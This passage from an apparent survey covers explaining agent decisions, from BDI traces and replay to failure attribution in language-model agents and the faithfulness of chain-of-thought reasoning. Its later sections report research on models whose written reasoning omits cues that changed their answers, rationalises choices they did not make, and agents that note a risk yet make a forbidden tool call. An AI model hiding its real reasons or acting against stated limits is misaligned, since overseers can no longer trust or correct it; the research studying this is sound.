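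Finally, the change has to leave the agent in a state that the program could have reached by itself. At step 15 of the Blocks World run, a developer could delete the agent's belief that b2 is blue. *Fetch* would no longer be applicable, and the agent would take b3 straight to the drop zone, which suggests that the belief was a cause of the failed attempt. But the agent would then remember visiting room 2 and not the colour of the block it saw there, which could not happen in an unedited run. A program with a plan for missing information might react to the missing colour instead of to the block.

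Restarting the run with b2 painted red would be safer. The agent would act as before up to step 14, but its beliefs at step 15 would match what it had seen. It would again take b3 straight to the drop zone. This replay tests the effect of the block's colour rather than the effect of the agent's belief about it. The two effects are the same here because the agent perceives colours correctly. If its camera sometimes mistook red for blue, the developer would need to change the colour and the perception separately.

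## Reasons that the trace does not record

Replaying a run can show whether a belief affected an action, but it cannot recover information missing from both the log and the program. Some of this information is about the agent, such as why the interpreter selected one applicable plan over another. The rest is about the agent's environment and programmers.

### What is missing

Suppose the ticket-booking agent has two applicable plans, one for using the venue's website and one for calling the venue, and the log shows that the interpreter selected the website plan. If the agent uses the default selection function, the reason is that the website plan comes first in the program. But the programmer may have supplied a function that compares booking fees or picks a plan at random. A log that contains only the choice would look the same in every case. Davies and Esfandiari accept this limit for Ex-Plan.

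Beliefs that the agent derives by rules are also missing. The garbage-collecting robot, r1, has a rule that appears in the log printed by Ancona and colleagues. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

```
at(P) :- pos(P,X,Y) & pos(r1,X,Y)
```

This means that r1 is at P if the two have the same coordinates. The second robot, r2, stands at (1,1). When r1 reaches that square, it begins to believe `at(r2)`, but the log records only its new position. A plan that requires `at(r2)` then becomes applicable, but Ex-Plan would find no logged event that changed the belief. Davies and Esfandiari suggest adding such changes to the trace, either as they happen or when a tool evaluates the condition. Here a tool could do so from the log alone, which contains both the rule and the positions.

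Internal actions run inside the agent's own software rather than in its environment, and their code may check conditions that are not in the plan. Suppose the household robot orders beer through an internal action that first checks the owner's bank balance. An explanation based on the plan and the belief base would leave out the balance. An action's effects can be missing too. In the AgentSpeaX case study, the entry for `next(slot)`, which moves the robot to the next location, has empty lists for both preconditions and effects, which may mean that there are none or that nobody specified them. Without a listed effect, the explainer can report that the robot believed there was garbage at its new location, but it cannot link this belief to the move.

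A trace also doesn't show whether a percept was true. The household robot ordered more beer because it perceived that there was none in the fridge. The log would be the same if the robot had missed a bottle behind the milk. Jason records that the belief came from perception, but not whether it was accurate. Ancona and colleagues leave changes in the environment out of their traces because they are studying the agent. The trace therefore supports the explanation that the robot *believed* the fridge had no beer, but a tool that rewords this as "because the fridge had no beer" may be wrong.

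Finally, the trace leaves out the programmer's reasons. The robot's plan is to order five beers. The programmer may have chosen five because the shop sells them in fives or because the owner drinks five a week, or may have typed a placeholder and forgotten it. The log contains the plan and the number, but an owner could not learn from it why the robot did not order two.

### Less detailed or wrong?

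According to Winikoff and colleagues, missing preconditions and effects can make AgentSpeaX's explanations less detailed, but never unsound. This holds for the bank balance, because the explainer leaves out any precondition that isn't on record, and the rest of the answer can still be true. But the answer falls short of another of the paper's aims, that a reply should contain "all (and only)" the relevant factors.

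Winikoff and colleagues also say that their other assumptions do not compromise soundness. One of these concerns derived beliefs. AgentSpeaX can use a simple rule, such as one that makes a room dirty if it contains visible debris, when the belief base contains everything the rule requires. It does not trace recursive rules, rules with negation, or conclusions that the agent could reach in several ways. This restriction is riskier, because the explainer treats a rejected plan's condition as false whenever it does not follow from the recorded beliefs. Consider a robot that can charge at either of two docks:

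```
free(D) :- dock(D) & not occupied(D)

near   +!charge : free(dock1)  <- goto(dock1); plug_in
far    +!charge : free(dock2)  <- goto(dock2); plug_in
```

Both docks are free, so both plans are applicable. The programmer's selection function picks *far* because the second dock charges faster. The explainer cannot use the rule for `free` because it contains a negation, so it cannot derive `free(dock1)` from the beliefs available to it. Under the paper's general rules, it would falsely report that the robot chose *far* partly because it did not believe that the first dock was free.

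Jason's default selection function prevents this error because it always takes the first applicable plan. The Jason version of the explainer considers only plans listed before the chosen one, and the interpreter would have taken *near* if it had been applicable. The earlier plans must therefore have failed their conditions, even if the log is incomplete. This is not guaranteed if a programmer replaces the selection function. A safer explainer would distinguish conditions that were false from those it cannot evaluate, and leave the second kind out of its explanations.

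### Plan order reported as preference

In AgentSpeaX's general rules, Winikoff and colleagues do not specify where the preference behind a valuing comes from. It can come from priorities set by the designer, an evaluation of the plans during the run, or the order of the plans in the library.

Counting plan order as a preference would give a strange answer for step 15 of the Blocks World run, where *fetch* won over *carry* only because it came first. The explanation would include:

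```
V:(carry < fetch, 15)
```

The programmer intended the context condition of *fetch* to exclude cases where the agent already had a blue block to deliver, but wrote it incorrectly. Put into words, the explanation would present this mistake as the agent's preference for fetching another blue block over delivering the one it had.

In other programs, the order is deliberate. A programmer who knows that the interpreter takes the first applicable plan may list the best option first and a last resort at the end. Nothing in the code distinguishes this from an accidental order. The version of AgentSpeaX for Jason does not treat order as preference, so it cannot explain why *fetch* was chosen. The explanation "*Fetch* came first in the program" would be accurate whether or not the order was deliberate, and it would have given the programmer a useful clue.

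### Having a reason and acting on it

Philosophers have long discussed a similar problem in explaining human action. In "Actions, Reasons, and Causes" (1963), Donald Davidson pointed out that someone can have a reason to do something, and do it, but not for that reason. A man who helps a friend move house may want both to be kind and to borrow the van afterwards. Both desires are reasons to help, but listing them does not show which of them he acted on. Davidson argued that the reason for which someone acts is one that causes the action.

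The *habit* agent from the umbrella example fits Davidson's description, since its belief that it is raining is a good reason to take an umbrella but not the reason it takes one. An observer would have to guess whether such a belief was a person's reason, but can tell from this agent's plan library, because the semantics lets a belief affect the choice of plan only through the plans' context conditions.

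For plan selection, a BDI semantics closes most of Davidson's gap. It defines what a belief or goal does, so one can check whether a given belief had any role in a choice. Some questions still depend on the definition of cause, as with the agent whose two plans both included taking the umbrella. The gap also remains wherever a program uses code that the semantics does not describe. A selection function or an internal action can read any belief, and the rules of the language do not determine how it uses that belief.

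Davidson later added a complication in "Freedom to Act" (1973). A climber wants to be rid of the weight of another man on his rope and knows that loosening his hold would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that he loosens it. His desire and belief caused this, but he did not do it for that reason. Similarly, a robot's belief base could grow so large that its interpreter slows down, a command arrives late and the gripper drops a block. The beliefs would have helped to cause the drop without being reasons for it. An explainer based on the semantics would rightly not present them as reasons, but it would also miss that they were causes, because the semantics does not cover running time.

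Philosophers also distinguish three kinds of reason. A justifying reason is a fact that counts in favour of an action. A motivating reason is the consideration that the person acted on, whether or not it was true. An explanatory reason is anything that explains why the person acted. When the household robot overlooked the bottle behind the milk, its motivating reason for ordering beer was that the fridge had none. This was false, so it did not justify the order. The explanatory reasons include the robot's belief that there was no beer and the bottle's hidden position, which the robot did not know about.

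A trace can supply some explanatory reasons, and it can also supply the motivating ones if one accepts the agent's beliefs and goals as its reasons. It does not show whether they were good reasons. Even with an empty fridge, five more beers might be a bad idea for an owner who is trying to drink less. The trace also does not show whose reasons they were. The goal came from the owner's request, the plan from the programmer, and the number of beers could have come from a shop that wanted to sell more. An explanation built from the trace attributes the goal, the plan and the number to the robot.

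### Are "beliefs" and "goals" only labels?

Some would object that a BDI program has no reasons, only data with suggestive names. Drew McDermott made a similar complaint in "Artificial Intelligence Meets Natural Stupidity" (1976). He wrote that researchers gave parts of their programs names such as UNDERSTAND and then treated the names as evidence of what the programs could do. He suggested trying a meaningless name such as G0034 instead.

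The household robot would behave exactly the same if its programmer replaced `available(beer,fridge)` with `g34` throughout the code, including the code that produces its percepts. The explanation of its order would then be that `g34` was missing from a table. This is still a correct causal explanation, because the missing entry did make the plan for getting beer inapplicable, but it contains nothing about beer. The robot's camera and the software that interprets the images connect the entry to beer, and the trace doesn't cover either of them.

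One reply, associated with Dennett, is that a system has beliefs and goals if attributing them to it reliably predicts what it does. On this view, the names are justified only as far as the predictions hold, which for the household robot is within narrow limits. A person who wanted to give someone a beer and found the shop closed might ask a neighbour, but the robot will do this only if it has a plan for it. Using the words "belief" and "goal" does little harm to programmers, since they can look up what the words mean in the semantics. But users who are told that the robot "wanted" to bring a beer may expect more persistence and flexibility than the program has.

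### Logging the grounds of a choice

The most direct remedy is to record the basis of each decision when the agent makes it. *Design Patterns for Explainable Agents (XAg)* (Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Davey, 2024) proposes a general structure for this called TriQPAN (trigger, query, process, action and notify). When something triggers a decision, the agent looks up information, processes it, acts, and then publishes a record of all these parts, including the criterion it used. The researchers built the structure into the part of the agent language SARL that handles goals and plans, so programmers get these records with little or no extra work.

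They tried it on the coffee example, in which Ann is out and the agent ends up with bad coffee from the kitchen. The designer gives each quality a number, and the agent multiplies the numbers to rate each plan:

| Plan | Quality | Cost | Condition | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | Bad (0.3) | None (1) | A staff card is available (1) | 0.3 |
| Office | Good (0.5) | None (1) | Ann is not there (0) | 0 |

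The record includes the values, the formula and the criterion, which is that the plan with the highest rating is chosen. It also includes the distances, 20 for the kitchen and 0 for the office, but the formula does not use them. A reader can therefore see that distance did not affect the choice, although the agent had this information and it could have been a reason.

These annotations explain a preference by its numbers, but the record doesn't show why bad coffee is worth 0.3, or to whom. The preference also depends as much on how the designer combines the numbers as on the numbers themselves. If Ann were in, the office would get a rating of 0.5. The shop sells very good coffee (1) at a high cost (0.5), so if the agent had money and used the same formula, the shop would also get 0.5. Some unrecorded rule would then have to break the tie. In the earlier version of the example, the options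 had the same descriptions, but Jo cared about quality first and would have gone to the shop.

The record is also accurate only if the programmer describes the criterion correctly. In the code that Rodriguez and colleagues give for choosing a plan, one line writes "highest applicability" to the record, and the next finds the plan with the highest rating. If someone changed the second line but not the first, the record would contain a false reason. Because the design requires each decision to depend only on its trigger and the information looked up, a tool can partly check the record by repeating the decision with the recorded inputs and comparing the actions. This could reveal a missing input, but not an incorrect description of the criterion. Writing the criterion once, as a formula that the program both runs and records, would be safer.

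Ancona and colleagues propose a similar record for agents that use a neural network to choose their actions. In their prototype, an agent learns to navigate an office. The network estimates the total future reward of each permitted move, and the record stores these estimates for the chosen move and its alternatives. It also shows whether the agent chose a move for its high estimate or at random, to explore. A tool can use this record to explain that the agent chose a move because its estimate was higher, but not why the network produced those estimates.

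### Linking decisions to requirements

None of these records contains the purpose of a plan. In *Requirements-based Explainability for Multi-Agent Systems*, Rodriguez, Thangarajah and Winikoff (2025) address this by connecting each decision to a requirement that developers and experts in the application write together before programming starts. For the coffee agent, the requirement begins with a purpose, which is that a researcher wants coffee in order to finish the experiments for a paper. Below this are scenarios in a fixed form. In one, if the agent believes a staff card is available and adopts the goal of getting coffee, the plan for kitchen coffee is applicable.

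Each decision's record contains the identifier of a requirement. When a user asks why the agent selected the kitchen plan, the explainer finds the record, looks up the requirement and reads a separate report on whether the decision complied with it. The answer then lists the agent's relevant beliefs and refers the user to the scenarios. A monitor also checks the agent's decisions while the agent runs. In tests, the system detected a range of errors that the researchers deliberately introduced, though the paper does not give the number.

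Unlike a trace, this identifies the person whose purpose the plan serves and states what should happen, independently of the code. The user still has to trust that the developer attached the right identifier and that the requirement expresses what people want. A requirement can also leave the same gaps as the program. The printed scenarios cover when each plan is applicable, but not which plan the agent should choose when several are applicable, so they would not explain a choice between Ann's office and the shop.

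In the Blocks World example, a scenario might state that *fetch* is applicable if the agent is not holding a block. This does not literally forbid *fetch* when the agent is holding one, so the choice at step 15 would comply. A second scenario, stating that *fetch* is not applicable while the agent is holding any block, would have exposed the fault the first time the agent posted `deliver` while holding one block and *fetch* was applicable to another. But someone would have had to anticipate that case and describe it correctly, which the programmer failed to do when writing the context condition.

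## Finding the faulty step in language-model agent traces

Developers can link a BDI agent's decision to a requirement because the agent chose between plans that somebody wrote. An agent that runs on a large language model usually has no such plans. It receives a task and a list of tools, and the model writes each action as text. Canale and Soulis (2026), in *ReplayRCA*, print the end of one such run, in which an agent for a simulated online shop had to compensate a customer for late deliveries. In shortened form, it reads:

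```
41  issue_refund(order 51623, 26.97)   ->  ok
42  issue_refund(order 89161, 2.66)    ->  ok
43  send_email(customer, ...)          ->  ok
44  finish(...)                        ->  ok
```

The run failed even though every call succeeded. A program that checked the shop's final state found that the required email was missing or incomplete. Failures without an error message are common. In *MAESTRO* (2026), they made up 75 per cent of failures in systems with several language-model agents.

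### What the log contains

The model only turns text into text. A surrounding program, called the harness, does everything else. As *Specification-based Security Evaluation of Real-World Agents Tool-Calling under Long-Horizon Context Tasks* (2025) describes it, the harness parses the model's output, runs the selected tool and adds the result to the next request. A detailed log of this loop has five main kinds of entry, some of which resemble parts of an AgentSpeak trace:

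| Entry | Where it comes from | Closest counterpart in AgentSpeak |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions and task | Developer and user | Initial goals |
| Messages in each request | Harness | Belief base |
| Reasoning text | Model | None |
| Tool call, with its arguments | Model | Action |
| Tool result | Tool | Percept |

The messages correspond only loosely to the belief base. They contain everything the model received in that request, but the log does not show which parts affected the output.

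Many tools store these logs in OpenTelemetry, a standard format that divides a run into "spans", each covering one operation such as a model call. In *TRAIL*, Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues (2025) collected 148 traces in this format. Those from research tasks averaged about 287,000 tokens (words or parts of words), and the longest had 7.5 million. GPT-4.1, one of the models they tested, could read only 1 million at once.

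Some rules can be checked from the tool calls alone. *AgentLTL* (2026) reduces a run to a sequence of calls, each with a name, arguments, a result and a position, and checks that sequence against rules about order. For example, a developer could require the agent to read the refund policy before issuing a refund. Like runtime verification of Jason agents, this method detects a broken rule but does not explain why the agent broke it.

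### Which part has a semantics

The harness is an ordinary program, so researchers can define its steps exactly. Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, does this with a small formal language. Leaving out memory, one pass through the loop looks roughly like this, where *s* is the text so far:

```
t  = model(s)                   the model writes some text
a  = parse(t)                   the harness extracts an action
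o  = run(tool(a), args(a))      the harness finds the tool and runs it
s' = s + format(o)              the harness adds the result to the text
```

The loop ends when the action is `terminate` or the agent reaches its maximum number of steps. These rules fully explain some behaviour. For example, if the developer sets a limit of 20 steps but forgets to provide the `terminate` tool, the agent will use all 20 steps whatever the model writes. They also explain why a tool ran: the model's output contained a call to it.

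Liu's rules do not explain why the model wrote that call. For the first line, they require only that the output be text, whereas AgentSpeak's rules define which plans were applicable and why. If Winikoff's method were applied here, the alternatives at each step would include every possible reply, with no condition to distinguish the actual reply from the rest. *Language-Based Agent Control* (2026) also treats the model as a function and assumes almost nothing about it. This is useful for proving guarantees that hold whatever the model writes. Liu, for example, proves that the loop ends if every model call and tool call ends.

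Even the harness can be hard to reconstruct. Liu checked 835 agent configuration files from GitHub and classed 94.1 per cent as structurally incomplete, but estimated that only 54 per cent of the warnings were correct. The missing parts were often in separate Python code, so an explainer would need that code as well as the configuration.

*AgentArmor* (2025) treats tool calls as function calls and the reasoning text before them as a function's internal logic. This helps track how data moves through a run, but nothing in the harness ensures that the reasoning text determines the tool call the way a function's code determines its output.

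### Naming the agent and the step

In failure attribution, a person or another language model reads a failed run and names the step where it went wrong. If the system has several agents, the reader also names the one responsible. A tool cannot work backwards from the failure through the conditions that led to it, because it has no rules for the model's choices.

Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?*, introduced a widely used test, Who&When. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 systems. An algorithm generated most of the systems for individual questions, while people designed the remaining one, Magentic-One. The questions require work such as browsing the web and reading files. The researchers define the decisive error as a mistake whose correction would have turned failure into success, and if there are several, they take the earliest:

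```
(i, t) is decisive   if   agent i made a mistake at step t,
                          the run failed, and
                          the run succeeds with the mistake corrected
                          and the later steps adjusted to be correct
```

The last line could make a trivial early mistake count as decisive, because if the later steps are all correct, the run may succeed even when the mistake at step t was harmless. In practice, the annotators looked for the most serious mistakes, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that seriousness can be subjective.

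Three experts labelled the runs by reading the logs, spending 23 to 31 hours each. They were unsure about 15 to 30 per cent of their labels and settled these by discussion. The labels therefore record what the experts thought would have happened, not the results of reruns. In *Repair or Resample?*, Luan, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured agreement among three annotators on a similar task, marking the earliest step where a correction was possible. All three chose the same step in 74 per cent of 536 failed runs, and at least two did in 96 per cent.

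The first results on Who&When were poor. At best, GPT-4o named the right agent in 53.5 per cent of cases, when it read the whole log at once, and the right step in 14.2 per cent, when it judged steps one at a time. Random guessing would have found the right step in 11.6 per cent of cases, averaged in the same way. GPT-4o did worse than that when it read the whole log at once, finding the right step in about 9 per cent of cases.

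Later systems do much better. *FALAT* (2026) follows the dependencies between steps instead of relying on a single reading of the log. This table shows how often each method found the exact step:

| Method | Generated systems (at most 10 steps) | Magentic-One (up to 130 steps) |
|---|---|---|
| Random guess | 19.1% | 4.2% |
| GPT-4o, whole log, given the right answer | 12.5% | 5.3% |
| GPT-4o, one step at a time, given the right answer | 25.5% | 7.0% |
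| Claude Sonnet 4 alone | 38.8% | 18.9% |
| FALAT | 46.0% | 29.1% |

The rows come from two papers, so the conditions may not match exactly. FALAT also named the right agent in 68 and 73 per cent of cases. Naming the agent is easier than finding the step. As *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out, a method can choose the wrong step and still name the right agent if that agent acted more than once.

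Deshpande and colleagues had annotators mark every error they found in the 148 traces, rather than a single decisive step, and assign each error a type. The annotators found 841 errors, 42 per cent of which were formatting mistakes or ignored instructions. The best model in 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro, scored only 11 per cent on identifying both the type and location of errors.

MAST, a third project from 2025, classifies failures without looking for a decisive step. According to *If You Want Coherence, Orchestrate a Team of Rivals* (2026), Cemri and colleagues created MAST by deriving 14 types of failure from 150 traces, with high agreement between annotators (κ = 0.88, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance). They then applied the types to more than 1,600 traces. Of these types, *Think Locally, Explain Globally* (2026) puts repeating steps without progress at 15.7 per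 cent and actions that contradict the agent's stated reasoning at 13.2 per cent.

### What the scores reward

A method can sometimes score well without reading the run. In *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution*, Naagarajan and Streif (2026) found that always naming the last step was right 67 to 96 per cent of the time on their data. Most of these failures were omissions, in which a customer-service agent gave up when it could still have finished the task. No single action had made success impossible, so the convention was to label the point where the agent gave up, which is near the end of the run.

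They also used a stricter definition, which a program can check. A step is decisive if it changes the database in a way that prevents the correct actions from producing the required result. Only 66 of 596 failures had such a step, and on these the last-step rule did little better than chance. Naagarajan and Streif recommend reporting how much a method improves on the best rule that ignores the content of the run. On other data, several published systems still clearly outperform the best such rule.

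Creating failures deliberately also avoids doubtful labels. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, a successor to the 2025 test, which was built by inserting one error into each of many successful runs and keeping the 12,326 runs that then failed. The step that caused each failure is known because it is the step that was changed. However, inserted errors may be easier to spot than agents' own errors, and natural failures often involve several mistakes.

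### Replaying a run with one step changed

Replay tests a diagnosis directly by replacing the action at the suspected step and letting the same model continue from there. Because the agent makes random choices, this takes many replays, including some that keep the original action for comparison. In one case study in *Counterfactual Rollout Replay* (2026), a coding agent failed because of a typo in an error message, and a single new attempt from the same point happened to avoid the typo and passed. The edit shows that the typo made the difference in that case, but in most runs one success could be luck.

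Suppose that a tester makes 20 replays of each kind:

```
original action      2 of 20 succeed    10%
replacement action  11 of 20 succeed    55%
difference                              45 percentage points
95% confidence interval                 about 16 to 65 points
```

If the replacement made no difference, a gap this large would arise by chance about 6 times in 1,000 (by Fisher's exact test, which suits small samples). The tester can therefore conclude that the replacement makes success more likely for this agent from this state, though the size of the improvement remains uncertain. About two of the 11 successes would probably have happened without the replacement, but the tester can't tell which two.

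The result does not establish that the failure began with the original action. Changing an earlier step might work just as well, and the nine altered runs that failed may contain other mistakes. The result also does not explain why the model chose the original action. The calculation assumes that the tester picked the step in advance. Someone who tried every step of a 60-step run, and accepted any result with a 1-in-20 probability of arising by chance, could expect about three false discoveries. With only five replays of each kind, a similar result of no successes against three would arise by chance about one time in six.

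### Replay experiments

Canale and Soulis used replay to score 13 language models as debuggers. Each model read 62 failed runs and proposed one replacement action for each run. The original agent then continued five times from the replacement and five times from its own action, and the score was the difference in success rates. The best model, Grok 4.7, raised the success rate by 51 percentage points (95 per cent interval 40 to 63), and the weakest raised it by 32. No two models differed significantly after correction for the number of comparisons. The replays from the agent's own action were needed for comparison because replays from a randomly chosen step succeeded 28 per cent of the time with nothing changed.

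In the run with the incomplete email, the models proposed repairs at three different steps:

| Replacement | Successes with it | Successes with the original action |
|---|---|---|
| Step 43: send a different email | 5 of 5 for seven models, 4 of 5 for two | 1 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up a particular order | 3 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 34: look up another order | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| Step 42: issue a different refund | 0 of 5 | 3 of 5 |

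The email is the best-supported repair, and the different refund may have made things worse. Looking up an order earlier may also have helped, although five replays are too few to be sure. Canale and Soulis argue that one failure can have several valid repairs. If an agent skips the refund policy at step 5 and issues the wrong refund at step 40, a developer can repair the run either by making the agent read the policy or by correcting the refund. Either repair may satisfy an operator, but finding where the mistake began requires a separate judgement.

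Agreement with other readers is a poor substitute for this test. If Canale and Soulis had scored the models by how often they chose the step that most of the others chose, GPT-6 Astra would have come first instead of eighth. A model may also be better at explaining a failure afterwards than at preventing it. GPT-6.1 Sol improved success by 45 points when it knew the run had failed, but by only 31 when it had to intervene during the run without knowing the outcome. Three other models showed no clear difference between the two tasks.

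Luan and colleagues studied 536 failures of three existing multi-agent systems on web tasks. Their tool, SymTrace, records every model reply and tool result. To replay a run, it restarts the system and supplies the recorded replies and results up to the chosen step, checking that each request matches the recording. From there, the models and tools respond live. Replays reproduced the same failure 81 per cent of the time, compared with 68 per cent for complete reruns.

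All these runs used a temperature of 0, the setting that removes deliberate randomness from a model's choice of words. Liu's semantics assumes that a model at this setting always gives the same reply to the same text. The reruns suggest that developers cannot rely on the whole system to be this consistent, though changes in the websites or tools may have caused some of the variation.

Retrying the whole task up to three times repaired at most 6.9 per cent of the failures, while a single correction at a suspicious step repaired 20.2 per cent. Measuring how much of this came from the correction requires unaltered replays from the same steps. Canale and Soulis note that earlier replay studies did not report these. *MASIF* (2026) includes them for seven combinations of agent system and task. Corrections clearly increased the number of rescued runs in four of the seven. In one of the other three,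 which involved mathematics problems, unaltered replays alone rescued 42.1 per cent of failed runs, and corrections added no clear benefit.

### Restoring and comparing real runs

Canale and Soulis could restore each state exactly because their shop is a deterministic simulation. Their software repeats every earlier action and checks that each result is identical before it changes anything. States are harder to restore in other environments. The checkpoints in *RippleCP* (2026), a study of coding agents, contain the agent's files and the information it has seen, but not running processes or open tool sessions. The researchers also cannot fix the model's random choices, so the difference between two runs can change direction when they repeat the comparison.

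Earlier states are also hard to restore when an agent operates a computer through its screen. *Lost in Recovery* (2026) repeats the recorded actions to return to an earlier state, but small differences in timing can mean that the screen no longer matches the recording. The researchers try up to three times and exclude cases where the replay still fails. This is reasonable, but it means the results apply mainly to tasks that are easy to reproduce.

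After the change, the altered run may soon have little in common with the original. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action a web agent had chosen at its first step. At the next step, the agent chose the same action in both runs in only 28 per cent of cases, and the wording of the pages it reached differed considerably. A debugger can still compare how the two runs end, but matching their later steps one by one would make little sense.

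Some tools try to combine diagnosis and repair. According to Canale and Soulis, AgentDebugX, an open-source toolkit from 2026, detects critical errors and feeds corrections back to the agent. These replay experiments mainly measure how many runs a correction rescues. Unlike the results of the Whyline studies, a high rescue rate does not show that developers understand a failure better.

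## Whether a model's written reasoning explains its action

If a language-model agent issued a refund without reading the refund policy, its chain of thought may be the only part of the log that gives a reason. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) calls a chain of thought faithful to the extent that its steps match the reasoning the model actually used. Researchers can't read that reasoning directly, so they have to test whether the chain of thought matches it.

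### Two routes to an action

No rule ties a model's action to its reasoning in the way that AgentSpeak ties a plan to its context condition. If *s* is everything the model has received so far, the process is roughly:

```
r = model(s)        the model writes its reasoning
a = model(s + r)    the model writes its action
```

The second line contains *s* as well as *r*, so a sentence in the instructions can influence the action either by shaping the reasoning or directly, without changing the reasoning. Habits from training also affect both lines without appearing in either text. Davidson's problem, that someone can have a reason without acting on it, is therefore open again.

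Models can also write convincing reasons for a choice they did not make. Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to choose between outcomes such as better animal welfare and cheaper food. They then began a new answer for the model that chose the option it had rejected. In 88 per cent of cases, the model argued for that option. The researchers had made the choice, so the argument cannot have produced it. A plausible argument is therefore weak evidence of how a choice came about. The result does not show that chains of thought are invented afterwards, because a chain of thought comes before the action.

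### Planting a hint

One way to test for omissions is to plant a cue that changes the answer and check whether the reasoning mentions it. In one version of this test, by Turpin and colleagues (2023), the correct answer to every example question in the prompt was option A. Models then chose A more often on new questions, but their reasoning gave other grounds for the choice. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* (2024) describes the result as unfaithful rationalization of answers that came from superficial cues.

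In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic applied the test to reasoning models, which are trained to write at length before answering. Their paper, *Reasoning models don't always say what they think*, compares answers to the same question with and without a hint. In simplified form, the measure is:

```
                  runs that switch to the hinted answer and mention the hint
mention rate  =  ------------------------------------------------------------
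                  runs that switch to the hinted answer
```

Chen and colleagues measured how often a model's written reasoning mentioned a hint that had changed its answer. If a hint changed the answer to 200 questions and the reasoning mentioned it in 36 of those cases, the rate would be 18 per cent. *Mind the GAP* (2026) cites their finding that the rates were often below 20 per cent.

Some answers change by chance, so a few of the switches may have nothing to do with the hint. Leaving the hint out of the written reasoning shows only that the explanation is incomplete. The model may have done the calculation it wrote down and also used the hint to resolve uncertainty about the answer.

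The rate also depends on the model and the hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an earlier comparison in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than non-reasoning models. However, the comparison used only one set of exam questions and one type of hint, which appealed to the model's tendency to agree with the user. *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026) reports that the position and form of a cue also matter, so a rate measured on exam questions may not apply to an agent that encounters cues in web pages and tool results. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) concerns differences between a model's thinking text and its final answer. A log that stores only the answer could omit the only mention of the cue.

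Planted hints are artificial, so *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* looks for inconsistencies on ordinary questions. Suppose someone asks a model whether one river is longer than another, and later asks the reverse. If the model answers "yes" both times, with a different argument each time, at least one answer is wrong. One such pair of answers may be a simple mistake. If the model keeps favouring "yes" over many pairs, it has probably fitted its arguments to the answer. Reasoning models did better than others on these tests but were still not entirely faithful.

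### Editing the reasoning

Hint experiments test whether the written reasoning omits causes of the model's answer. To test whether the reasoning itself affects the answer, researchers change the text and let the model continue. Lanham and colleagues did this with Claude models in 2023 by cutting the reasoning short, inserting mistakes and rewording it. *Dissociation of Faithful and Unfaithful Reasoning in LLMs* reports that models could still reach the correct answer after such changes.

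*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) separates two questions about a model's written reasoning. Cutting the text short tests whether the model needs it, while inserting an error tests whether a wrong step still constrains what the model writes or does next. A model might need some written steps but still recover from a wrong one.

An unchanged answer is hard to interpret because a model may rely on its written steps in the original run, then reach the same answer another way when a test removes them. Parcalabescu and Frank object more generally that such tests measure whether a model's outputs are consistent, not how it works internally.

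A changed action is more informative. *Computation, Not Memory* (October 2026) tests two small models as agents that move files. Each test has two versions of the same history, one with a file locked and one with it unlocked. The model writes its reasoning for each version, and the researchers swap the two texts. When given the reasoning written for the unlocked version, Qwen3-8B moved the locked file in 43 of 114 pairs, and Qwen3.5-9B in 41 of 104.

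A further test with Qwen3-8B suggests that the history rarely overruled the text, even though these rates were under 40 per cent. Here the agent had to work out from an announced change whether the file was locked. With the swapped reasoning, it moved the locked file in 39 pairs. When the researchers kept the reasoning fixed and changed only the history, whether the agent moved the file changed in at most two pairs. The lock recorded in the history was therefore rarely the reason the agent left a locked file alone.

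In these tests, the written reasoning controlled the action, but reasoning can control an action without fully explaining it. If a misleading file name had led the model to write that the file was unlocked, the action would still have followed from the reasoning, but the reasoning might not have mentioned the file name. The swap also puts the model in a state it would probably not have reached by itself, as editing the belief base did to the agent in the Blocks World replay.

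Other research on agents suggests that written reasoning sometimes comes after the decision it appears to explain, or misrepresents the reason for it. *Therefore I am. I Think* (2026) reports that linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's internal activations, detected the decision to call a tool before the model had written any reasoning. This could partly reflect easy cases, such as a question about tomorrow's weather, which makes a call to a weather service likely whatever the model writes. The researchers therefore also suppressed or injected the signal to see how the later reasoning changed, which is a better test of whether the early decision shapes the text.

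*Mind the GAP* looks for cases where an agent's reasoning explicitly mentions a risk and the agent then makes the forbidden tool call anyway. The researchers find these cases by matching set phrases, so they may miss warnings in unusual wording. Such reasoning is useful to someone monitoring the agent, but it gives reasons against what the agent did.

### When a task needs the written steps

A common reply to the hint experiments is that the hints were too easy to use, since a model can copy an answer from its prompt without writing anything about it. Von Arx, Deng and colleagues made this argument in *CoT may be highly informative despite "unfaithfulness"* (2025), a post for METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models. They used hints that took more work to apply. When the model couldn't do that work without writing, it almost always wrote the work down.

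*From Decorative to Load-Bearing* likewise reports that the causal role of the written reasoning depends on how difficult the task is. A developer can test whether the reasoning matters for a particular agent by running the task with and without a chain of thought. If the agent succeeds only with the chain of thought, the written steps probably contributed to the result.

However, a model can do some non-trivial work without writing it down. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.5 the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, and it answered correctly without writing any steps. Using a method described below, they found the intermediate results, 21 and 42, in its activations. They also found that models had difficulty with such arithmetic while holding another concept in mind. The limits of this ability differ between models, so a test result for one model may not hold for its successor.

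Written reasoning may be a better guide to a model's calculations than to its motives. An agent that has to plan twenty tool calls may need to write the plan down. Deciding to ignore a refund policy takes no calculation, so the model may not need to write down its reason. *Lie to Me* cites research that distinguishes faithfulness from "monitorability" and finds that a model can appear faithful yet be hard to monitor because its reasoning omits key factors. In September 2026, OpenAI reported reduced monitorability for its model GPT-6 Astra.

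### Inferring a motive in the Hugging Face incident

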